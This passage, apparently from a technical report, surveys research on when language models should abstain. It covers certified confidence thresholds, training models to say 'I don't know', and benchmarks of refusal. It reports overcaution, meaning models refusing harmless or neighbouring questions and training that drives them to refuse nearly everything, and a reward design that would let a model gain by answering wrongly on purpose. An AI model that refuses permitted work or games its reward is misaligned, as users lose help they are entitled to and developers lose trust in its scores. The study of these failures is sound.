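The labels also have to be right. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of a model's longer answers by hand and found that a standard word-overlap measure had misjudged 45 of them. They instead had a language model rate whether two answers matched, and set the cut-off so that it made 4 mistakes in the 100. By their calculation, the true error rate could still be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

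Labeling mistakes can make the threshold too high or too low, depending on their direction. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, coverage fell from 85% to 8.5%, but the error rate stayed within the target. Most of the accepted answers were right, so the flips mostly marked right answers as wrong, which raised the threshold. A lenient grader would mark wrong answers as right, and the certified threshold would be too low.

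### A separate threshold for each subject

A guarantee on the average error rate doesn't rule out a high error rate in one subject. Suppose a system makes 18 errors in 900 general answers (2%) and 20 errors in 100 legal ones (20%). Its overall error rate is 3.8%, with a 95% upper bound just under 5%, so it meets a 5% target despite its error rate on legal questions.

Instead of barring law and losing 80 right answers, the designer can set a stricter confidence threshold for it:

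answer if *c*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *θ*₍g(x)₎

Here *g*(*x*) is the subject that a topic classifier assigns to the request. The system still answers legal questions when the model is confident enough. The designer can also choose a different target error rate for each subject, such as 1% for drug doses and 10% for film trivia.

The guarantee then covers the questions the classifier labels as legal. A legal question that it mislabels as general gets the general threshold. The designer should therefore sort the calibration questions with the same classifier the system will use, even if a lawyer would sort some of them differently.

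The main difficulty is getting enough labelled data. Showing that legal answers meet a 5% error target takes at least 59 error-free answers, and if a strict threshold lets the system answer only 30% of legal questions, someone has to check about 200 questions to get them. To be 95% confident that ten subjects all meet the target, the designer has to certify each at 99.5% confidence, which takes 104 error-free answers per subject, or 1,040 in total, compared with 59 for a single overall guarantee.

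Salem and colleagues measured how coverage depends on the number of labels. Twenty-five labelled science questions were too few to certify any threshold for Llama-3.1-8B at a 10% error target, which requires at least 29. The model answered 28% of new questions with 50 labels, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500.

They also built a hierarchy for groups with too few labels. The system tries the threshold for the most specific group first and moves to a broader group if there is no such threshold or the answer fails it. This can weaken protection for a particular subject. If a legal answer fails the legal threshold but passes the general one, the system gives it, and the general guarantee covers only the mixture of questions that reach that stage. A designer who needs a guarantee for law should make the system abstain when an answer fails the legal threshold.

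On the science questions, separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 85% to 48%. About 11 percentage points of that drop came from the correction for testing several groups. The error rate fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the 10% target, so the system withheld many answers it could have given. But separate thresholds protect against a change in the mix of questions. In one test, such a change caused a single threshold to miss its target in 47% of trials.

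These results are only indirect evidence for thresholds by subject, because the groups were difficulty levels. Salem and colleagues also tested real subjects on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, but at a 10% target their small models answered almost nothing. Stronger models would make fewer errors and so need to abstain less, but they would require the same minimum number of labels per subject.

### Certifying a topic classifier

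A designer can use the same arithmetic to certify a topic classifier's miss rate, the share of barred requests that it lets through. Tong and colleagues developed the method for problems such as cancer diagnosis, where one kind of error is much worse than the other. The designer collects barred requests that weren't used to build the classifier and scores them. With 59 requests, setting the threshold at the lowest score certifies a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 93 requests, the second-lowest score gives the same guarantee, even though one of the collected requests gets through.

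Trying several thresholds requires no correction here, because raising the threshold never reduces the number of misses. But proving a low miss rate requires many examples. A limit of 1% takes 299 requests with no misses, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995.

Finding those requests is hard. If 100 requests in every million are harmful, as in the earlier example, reviewers would have to read about 590,000 randomly chosen requests to find 59. They can't read only the requests the classifier flagged, because that would leave out all the harmful requests it missed. The false-alarm rate is much easier to certify because harmless requests are plentiful.

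The designer could instead ask experts to write barred requests. The certificate would then apply only to requests like those, and would not hold if real misusers phrase theirs differently to get past the filter.

How hard it is to certify an error rate also depends on what the label means. Experts can usually agree on whether a question concerns virology, and honest researchers ask enough of these questions to fill a calibration set. A designer could therefore certify that the classifier catches at least 95% of ordinary virology questions. Certifying that it catches 95% of requests from people who intend harm would require a representative sample of requests known to come from such people.

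## Training the model to abstain, or filtering its answers afterwards

The thresholds in the previous section filter a model's answers without changing the model. A developer can instead train the model to decide when to say "I don't know". The system then needs no separate confidence score, but the developer can no longer change its coverage by moving a threshold.

### Labelling what the model doesn't know

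*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early method, has a model answer every question in a training set and checks the results against an answer key. It then fine-tunes the model on the key's answers, adding "I am sure" where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong. In one variant, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer.

On three sets of unanswerable questions, the trained models declined 87% to 99% of the questions, while the original models declined 2% to 28%, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. The paper calls refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. However, these three sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

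A later experiment by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, shows that this can happen. They trained a model on a version of these labels, sampling 256 answers to each factual question in the training set and changing the label to "I don't know" if none was right. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the trained model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, whereas the original model got 83.0% right. The trained model still abstained on the new task but could not tell when it should.

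The labels also go out of date. They record what the model knew before training, and training changes what it knows.

### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues' own method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's responses and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and compares each score with the others:

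advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. A reward that counts only right answers scores both −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. With TruthRL's scores, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, so training favours abstaining. In a group with three right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average score is 0.4, which is above the abstention's score of 0, so training discourages abstaining. Training favours abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1.

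Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL also did well on GSM8K, where it abstained on 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right. But training changed both how well the model answered and when it abstained, and we can't separate the two effects using these totals.

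### Answering better or abstaining better

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared training a model to abstain with filtering the original model's answers. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. In each of the nine settings, they adjusted the filter until its coverage matched that of the trained model, then compared the selective risk of the two.

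At a fixed coverage, a method can reduce errors by answering better or by withholding more of the wrong answers. The study calls these answering ability and distinguishing ability, and relates them to risk as follows:

*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*_ans − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_dis

Here *r* is the selective risk, *c* is the coverage and *r*₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions. *G*_ans is the number of errors training corrects minus the number it introduces, all divided by the number of questions answered. *G*_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model gets wrong.

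Suppose the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and both methods answer 700. If 85% of the filter's 300 abstentions are on questions the original model got wrong, it withholds 255 wrong answers and leaves 145 errors in 700 answers, a risk of 20.7%. Now suppose the trained model abstains on just as many of those questions, but also corrects 60 of the remaining errors and introduces 25 new ones. It makes 110 errors, a risk of 15.7%, and the 5-point difference is entirely due to its more accurate answers.

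The measured averages across the nine settings were close to this example:

| Method | Well-placed abstentions (*G*_dis) | Gain from better answers (*G*_ans) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter using average token log-probability | 59.5% | None |
| Filter using P(True) | 74.8% | None |
| Filter using semantic entropy | 84.6% | None |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

TruthRL seems much better than the weakest filter at choosing when to abstain, but no better than semantic entropy. Its answers are still better, and semantic entropy takes more compute to run. An abstaining model leaves no answer to grade, so the study judges each abstention by what the original model would have said. This means it can't detect cases where the model learned the right answer in training but withheld it.

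### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If the advantage comes from answering better, a developer can train for accuracy alone and filter the answers afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They compared it with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a 2026 method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. The table shows each method's average selective risk. Coverage is equal only within a column, so figures in different columns are not comparable.

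| Method | At R-Tuning's coverage (43% on average) | At TruthRL's coverage (56%) | At UCPO's coverage (41%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model trained to abstain | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Original model with semantic entropy | 23.6% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
| TAPS with semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| TAPS with a probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter applied to the original model without any training. TruthRL was more competitive. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS with a probe had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. That advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where TAPS was about 5 points better. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points worse. Adjustable coverage is therefore a stronger reason than fewer errors to choose TAPS over TruthRL.

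Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but it often made Llama's token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy much worse at ranking answers. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after training. Developers need to check for this side effect, since keeping the old confidence score could lose them part of the benefit.

Filtering can also help a model that already abstains. TruthRL's version of Qwen3-8B, with a probe added to filter its answers, sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage. But a filter can only remove answers, so it can't raise coverage above the trained model's own.

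All these tests used short factual questions, and each model was trained on questions from the same dataset it was tested on. The results provide little evidence about long answers or unfamiliar subjects.

### Why trained models get stuck at one answer rate

In principle, a developer could control TruthRL's coverage by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, answering pays when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *a*, or:

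*p* > (1 + *a*)/2

Raising *a* from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore raise the threshold from 25% to 75% and make the model much more cautious. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests, it hardly made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, at *a* = −0.5 and 72.7% at both 0 and 0.5. On another benchmark, PopQA, the share of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered actually rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased. In eight of the nine settings, the shares answered by the three versions were within 5 points of one another.

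Changing the reward gave little gradual control over how often the model abstained. At *a* = −1, where an abstention scores the same as an error, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its coverage dropped abruptly, and raising *a* further had little consistent effect. Wei and colleagues had more success on CRAG, where the same change from −0.5 to 0.5 raised abstention from 15% to 34%, but each new setting still required another training run.

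*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* offers an explanation for part of this. Suppose a group of five responses contains one answer and four abstentions. A wrong answer gets an advantage of −2 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A right answer gets +2. Once a model rarely answers, training therefore pushes it towards a 50% threshold, whatever penalty the developer chose.

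The same paper describes a more serious failure, in which the model almost stops answering. This can happen when the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points on average. Training then makes the model less likely to answer any question, even an easy one. As answers become rare, the model seldom produces the right answers that would reverse the change.

Developers usually add a second penalty for moving too far from the original model. This should prevent the problem, but the penalty's pull fades along with the reward signal as the model stops answering. If *p* is now the probability of answering at all, both are multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which falls from 0.25 when *p* is 50% to about 0.001 when *p* is 0.1%. Meanwhile the average training score rises towards zero, which looks like progress.

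In experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering also fell sharply within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

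The paper's remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, then apply the threshold in use. The training score has two parts:

score = *k* × *Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

*Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *c* is the reported confidence, and *k* sets the value of being right. Without the first part, which rewards right answers, a model could raise its score by answering wrongly on purpose. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% scores 1. With *k* = 2, the scores become 1.39 and 1, so the more accurate model scores higher. This training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%.

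The researchers built their training sets to meet the condition for collapse, used one family of models, and had the model's first word determine whether it answered or refused. TruthRL may have avoided a full collapse because its training questions were easier for its model. A developer can check for the condition before training by scoring the original model's answers to all the training questions. If the average score is below zero, the training run is at risk of collapse.

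### One mechanism or two?

A confidence filter doesn't change the model's weights, so its safety refusals stay as they were. Training a model to abstain when unsure could change its safety refusals if both behaviors depend on the same internal mechanisms.

The study by Son and colleagues suggests that they partly do. One of its 213 sets of matched prompts asks for these phone numbers:

| | Should decline | Should answer |
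|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | A character in a made-up novel | The Library of Congress |
| **Safety** | A named person in the user's apartment building | The building's management office |

As the first section described, the internal shifts towards the two refusals were similar (0.70 to 0.79), and detectors trained on safety refusals worked much better on knowledge refusals than the reverse. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The two kinds of refusal differed markedly only in the last layers. In those layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the safety side of the difference favoured "illegal" and "privacy". Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, showed the same overlap and the same imbalance in detector transfer.

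The prompts may exaggerate the overlap. In the example, both rows replace an individual's phone number with an institution's, so some of the shared shift could reflect privacy. The other categories also concern sensitive matters, such as fraud, weapons and surveillance. A question about an obscure birthday would be a cleaner test of ignorance.

Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?* (2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the safety and ignorance directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.18. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results. When Aaliyan changed the safety direction enough to alter safety refusals substantially, abstention for ignorance rose only from 82% to 88%, a difference that could be due to chance.

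*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) measured directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Yet strengthening any of the directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal. Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of internal features that many kinds of refusal share, alongside others specific to each kind.

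The degree of overlap therefore seems to depend on the prompts and the method of measurement. Two directions with low geometric similarity can still affect the same behaviour, so changing one refusal may also affect the other.

### Why a model answers when it has signs that it shouldn't

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied abstaining out of ignorance separately from refusing for safety. Just before a model wrote its first word, they took the score of the most likely word to begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely word to begin an abstention. A positive result means the model leans towards answering.

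They then looked for the components of the model that determine this margin, which they call the circuit. In ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, the circuit contained a median of 5.2% of the components. Those that favour answering tended to act earlier, and those that favour abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions. Even strengthening the abstention components a thousandfold didn't eliminate these errors.

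The circuit's activity already contained the information needed for a better decision. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on this activity, and it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own leaning. It also reduced refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%. On two question sets not used in training, the average gain was about 7 points. This supports using an external filter to read the model's internal signals, although the study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

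### Measuring both refusals after training

The clearest evidence that the two refusals interact comes from behaviour. Before their internal analysis, Son and colleagues fine-tuned three models on knowledge refusals, safety refusals or both. The safety data also included harmless requests that the model should answer. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Trivia questions declined (TriviaQA) |
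|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% | 17.2% |
| Knowledge only | 65.5% | 31.4% | 59.6% | 39.7% |
| Safety only | 57.4% | 64.8% | 12.4% | 32.3% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8% | 69.4% | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6% | 95.4% | 74.8% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 55.4% | 70.8% | 16.0% | 47.9% |

Safety training alone made all three models decline more trivia questions, and knowledge training alone made all three refuse more harmful requests. Knowledge training also made Llama and Qwen refuse more harmless requests, while Gemma's refusal rate for these fell from an already high 83% to 69%.

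The order of training made a large difference. Llama lost about 1 point of general knowledge when knowledge training came first and 16 points when safety training came first. Putting safety training first also left it refusing three-quarters of harmless requests. Qwen and Gemma showed the same pattern, with smaller losses of general knowledge. The harmless examples in the safety data may have corrected the excessive caution from knowledge training, which they could do only if they came second. The study tried one training method for each kind of refusal, so the best order could differ with other data.

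The knowledge-trained Llama's wrong answers on trivia fell from 20% to 9%, but its refusals of harmless requests more than doubled. A developer who tested it only on trivia would have missed the added refusals and considered the training a success. After any training run, developers should therefore measure refusals on four sets of prompts: harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, questions the model can answer and questions it can't. This includes the accuracy training in TAPS, which changes the model's weights even though the abstention rule stays outside the model.

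## Testing both rules on requests nobody planned for

Testing a model on four sets of prompts covers only the requests a developer thought to include. Users will also ask about other things, so the developer needs to know how well each rule works beyond the examples used to build it.

A topic rule generalizes well if it blocks questions on the barred topic that its designer didn't list, but allows questions on neighbouring topics. A rule against virology should block a question about a virus the designer never mentioned, but not one about the bacteria in yoghurt. A confidence rule generalizes well if its error rate stays about the same on new kinds of question. If 10% of the history answers that pass a confidence threshold are wrong, about 10% of the tax law answers that pass it should be wrong too.

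### Barring rivers and asking about the Nile

In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) tested topic rules on harmless subjects, such as rivers. Safety training already makes models refuse many dangerous requests, so the effect of a new rule is easier to see on harmless ones. Their benchmark, SELECT, uses 394 concepts from YAGO, a database that records how things are related. For example, the Nile comes under rivers, and rivers come under bodies of water. SELECT also has 156 combinations of concepts, such as drinking whisky in parks. GPT-4o wrote 11,820 questions about single concepts and 3,120 about combinations.

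When the barred concept is rivers, the model should refuse questions about rivers and about the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans or about bodies of water in general. The researchers compared five ways of making it do so:

- a plain instruction in the prompt
- an instruction with six worked examples, which also asks the model to reason first
- activation steering, with a detector for the barred concept
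- fine-tuning on example refusals and answers
- fine-tuning followed by preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two replies

They used six models that newer ones have since replaced: two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers could use only prompts on the two GPT models, which are closed. These are the averages across models:

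| Technique | Named concept refused | Subtypes refused | Neighbours wrongly refused | Neighbours wrongly refused (combinations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 74% | 51% | 15% | 31% |
| Instruction with examples | 94% | 73% | 25% | 40% |
| Steering | 87% | 61% | 14% | 36% |
| Fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 31% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 63% | 46% | 15% | 31% |

In 16 of the 24 pairings of technique and model, the model refused more than 80% of questions about the named concept. Refusal rates were 19 percentage points lower on average for questions about subtypes of that concept. The drop was only 7 points with fine-tuning alone, compared with 21 to 26 points with prompting and steering.

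However, fine-tuning also refused neighbouring questions most often. Suppose a geography app that bars questions about rivers receives 100 questions about particular rivers and 100 about neighbouring subjects such as oceans. At the average rates, fine-tuning would refuse 79 of the river questions and 31 of the others, while steering would refuse 61 and 14. Vasisht and colleagues therefore suggest fine-tuning for new forms of misuse, where failing to refuse is harmful, and steering for narrow subjects, where over-refusal is the greater concern.

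Some of fine-tuning's lead may come from its training data, which had as many questions about subtypes as about the concept itself. The prompt with worked examples included only two questions about subtypes, and the plain instruction had none. Adding subtypes to the prompt might therefore narrow the gap.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With worked examples, the smallest Gemma model refused 99% of questions about the named concept and 98% about its subtypes, but it also refused 77% of neighbouring questions, so it was refusing most questions whether or not the rule covered them.

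Gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing that the Nile is a river, could explain only about 35% of the missed subtypes. Vasisht and colleagues checked this by asking each model whether the subtype belonged to the concept. In the other cases the model knew that it did and still answered the request, so a more knowledgeable model won't necessarily follow a topic rule better.

All five techniques refused more neighbouring questions when the barred concept was a combination, such as "water bodies in England". A model with that rule should still answer questions about England in general and about water bodies in Africa. Fine-tuning, which had offered the best balance on single concepts, wrongly refused 52% of neighbouring questions for combinations. Many real rules bar combinations too. The civics tutor's ban on election propaganda, for example, shouldn't stop it discussing propaganda in a history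 lesson.

The study identified refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases, which was about 94% accurate on a hand-checked sample. It didn't test a separate topic classifier like the one on Claude Fable 5, so these losses may be larger or smaller in such a system.

### Words that trigger refusals

A model can also refuse a harmless request because of a single word. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, describe a fine-tuned Llama model that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. They suspected the cause was the stock apology that opens many replies in safety-training data.

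To test this, they separated the apology from the explanation that follows it. They then fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest, the set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and on two sets of harmful requests:

| Safety replies in training | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
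|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Apology in 15 different wordings, and explanation | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the specific request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the apology greatly reduced false refusals but led to a few more answers to harmful requests. Replacing it with "Thank you for asking!" gave 44%, only slightly better than the apology. Many of the false refusals therefore seem to come from starting every safety reply with the same words, whatever they mean.

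Kim and Kim then trained five versions of Llama, one for each chosen word. In each version's training data, the apology appeared only in replies to harmful requests containing that version's word, about 51 of the 256. They tested every version on 50 harmless questions for each of the five words.

| Word in the harmless question | Answered with no apologies in training | Answered with the apology tied to this word | Answered with it tied to another word |
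|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For all five words, the model answered least often when the apology was tied to that word. The effect was sometimes small. For "kill" it was three questions out of 50, and most of the drop for "money" occurred no matter which word the apology was tied to. But the consistent direction suggests that models learn to associate particular words with refusing.

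These experiments concern general safety training, but fine-tuning a model to follow a topic rule could cause the same problem. A model that has seen the word "virus" only in requests it must refuse might also refuse to help remove a computer virus. The results support refusals that explain what is wrong with the particular request. Adding permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones should also help, as it did for the civics tutor.

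### The same confidence on unfamiliar questions

A confidence rule needs no list of subjects, so it applies to a new subject immediately, but its threshold may not work there. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* using BERT, which is much smaller than today's language models. They trained it to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset, then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, which used sources such as news articles and web pages.

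BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and between 18% and 48% on the other datasets. Its confidence was lower on unfamiliar questions, but not low enough to match its accuracy. When it was 60% confident, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere.

An overall calibration check could miss this problem. If equal numbers of these answers came from familiar and unfamiliar sources, about 62% would be right, close to the stated 60%. The designer would conclude that the score was reliable, even though it was too low for one group and too high for the other.

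The researchers' remedy was a small separate model, a calibrator, which predicted whether each answer was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest answer probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and one of the unfamiliar datasets, then tested it on a mixture that included a different unfamiliar dataset. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right:

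| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT's own confidence | 48% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 54% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 75% |

Examples of one kind of unfamiliar question helped only a little with another kind. They helped most when the two kinds were similar, as with two datasets that both used snippets from web pages. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

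A designer might instead make the system abstain on anything unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues considered this too conservative, because BERT got 40% to 50% of the questions right in most of the unfamiliar datasets. The rule would discard those right answers, much as a topic rule does when it bars a subject the model partly knows.

### Better ranking that still loses points

Terven and colleagues ran a similar test on a more recent model, Qwen3-14B, in October 2026. The model answered each question, and a separate scoring step determined whether to show the answer. One scorer was the original model's P(True), recalibrated on 500 TriviaQA questions. The other was a learned selector, a version of Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on 8,000 graded answers to TriviaQA questions.

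They then used both scorers on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and, without adjusting them, on 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. Never answering scores 0. The table averages coverage and score over thresholds of 65% and 85%, and its error rates pool the answers given at both thresholds.

| Test and scorer | Coverage | Wrong answers among those given | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
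| TriviaQA, P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA, learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open, P(True) | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open, learned selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter and made fewer errors. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions and the selector answered about 21%. On NQ-Open, the selector did better than the filter but worse than never answering.

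The selector still ranked answers fairly well on NQ-Open. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.65 for P(True), and slightly above the 0.78 P(True) scored on TriviaQA. Its main problem was that its probabilities were too high. At the 65% threshold, at most 35% of the answers should have been wrong, but 46% were. At the 85% threshold, the limit was 15%, but 34% were wrong. Grading some NQ-Open answers and using them to recalibrate the scores might have corrected much of this overconfidence without retraining the selector, but the study didn't include this step.

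Some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes, because the automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a reference list. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. Correcting these labels left the TriviaQA advantage almost unchanged and raised the selector's NQ-Open score to about −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006. On NQ-Open, the selector may therefore have been no worse than never answering, but there is no good evidence that it was better.

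Training the model itself to abstain didn't solve the problem either. Terven and colleagues trained four versions with reinforcement learning, and all four scored below zero on NQ-Open. The best answered 10% of the questions and was wrong on 48.5% of those.

### Questions without a good answer

The questions in TriviaQA and NQ-Open all have answers. Users also ask questions that have no answer, or that leave out an essential detail, such as a dog's weight when they ask how much medicine to give it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers more than 35,000 questions like these from 20 datasets. They include questions with unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts, missing details and unclear intentions, as well as matters of opinion.

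The researchers tested 20 models and found that size made almost no difference to how well they abstained. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. When the right response was to abstain, two reasoning models did so 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from.

The decline also affected mathematics, a subject that reasoning training emphasises. The researchers made problems unanswerable by deleting the background information and leaving only the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing numbers. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

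In their written reasoning, the models often expressed doubts that they left out of the final answer. A designer could count those doubts as abstentions, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that this also flagged more questions the model should have answered. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without adding many unnecessary abstentions.

*RefusalBench*, the test of unreliable source material, started with questions that leading models had answered correctly, then used language models to alter the question or the documents in 176 ways. One change replaced "the East India Company" with "the company" and added a sentence about its Dutch rival, which made the question ambiguous. Some changes were mild enough that a good model should still answer, so a model that always refuses would do badly.

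Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy with one document, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best with several, at 47.4%. A refusal counted as accurate only if the model also gave the right reason, so these scores understate how well the models protect a user who only needs to avoid a bad answer. The next table ignores the reason and shows how often models answered when they should have refused, averaged across all the models tested.

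| Flaw | Answered anyway, one document | Answered anyway, several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50% | 32% |
| Contradiction | 12% | 44% |
| Missing information | 12% | 57% |
| False premise | 4% | 12% |
| Wrong level of detail | 6% | 53% |
| Request for opinion or prediction | 10% | 33% |

When given one document, models refused most of the time, except when the question was ambiguous. When given several, they answered more than half of the questions whose key information was missing, perhaps because related material in another document resembled it. Tests on single documents could therefore badly mislead a designer about how a system will handle a search that returns ten.

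Models also tended to refuse either too often or too rarely. On single-document cases, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the flawed ones, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Raising a confidence threshold would probably not have helped much, because models gave their own confidence the highest possible rating more than 73% of the time, and only 40% to 69% of those responses were correct.

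### What newer models do

The models in these two benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, but more recent tests partly overlap with them. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench, in which some passages don't contain the answer. Frontier models wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without extra training answered 29% to 51%. Training the open-weight models for this task reduced both their wrong answers and their unnecessary abstentions.

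*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models did worse on questions that called for abstention than on answerable ones, while the ordinary versions did better. The reasoning models also wrote long chains of reasoning when they should have stopped. As the title indicates, rewarding efficient reasoning improved their abstention.

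Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Every question had an option to abstain. They asked each question with the right answer among the options, then again with a wrong answer in its place. The table shows four of the models, and its last column is an estimate from the published rates.

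| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Accuracy when it answered, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | About 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | About 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | About 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | About 58% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points across all eight models. The increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

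Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake when the right answer is present. But under a confidence rule, a model should abstain if it doesn't know which option is right. Astra's 63% may therefore partly reflect good judgement, since Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it answered.

Astra was much worse at detecting that the right answer was missing. It answered 37% of the questions when the right answer was present and 26% when every option was wrong. Across both conditions, about 46% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 8% when the right answer was present. Setting a threshold using only well-formed questions would not reveal this higher error rate.

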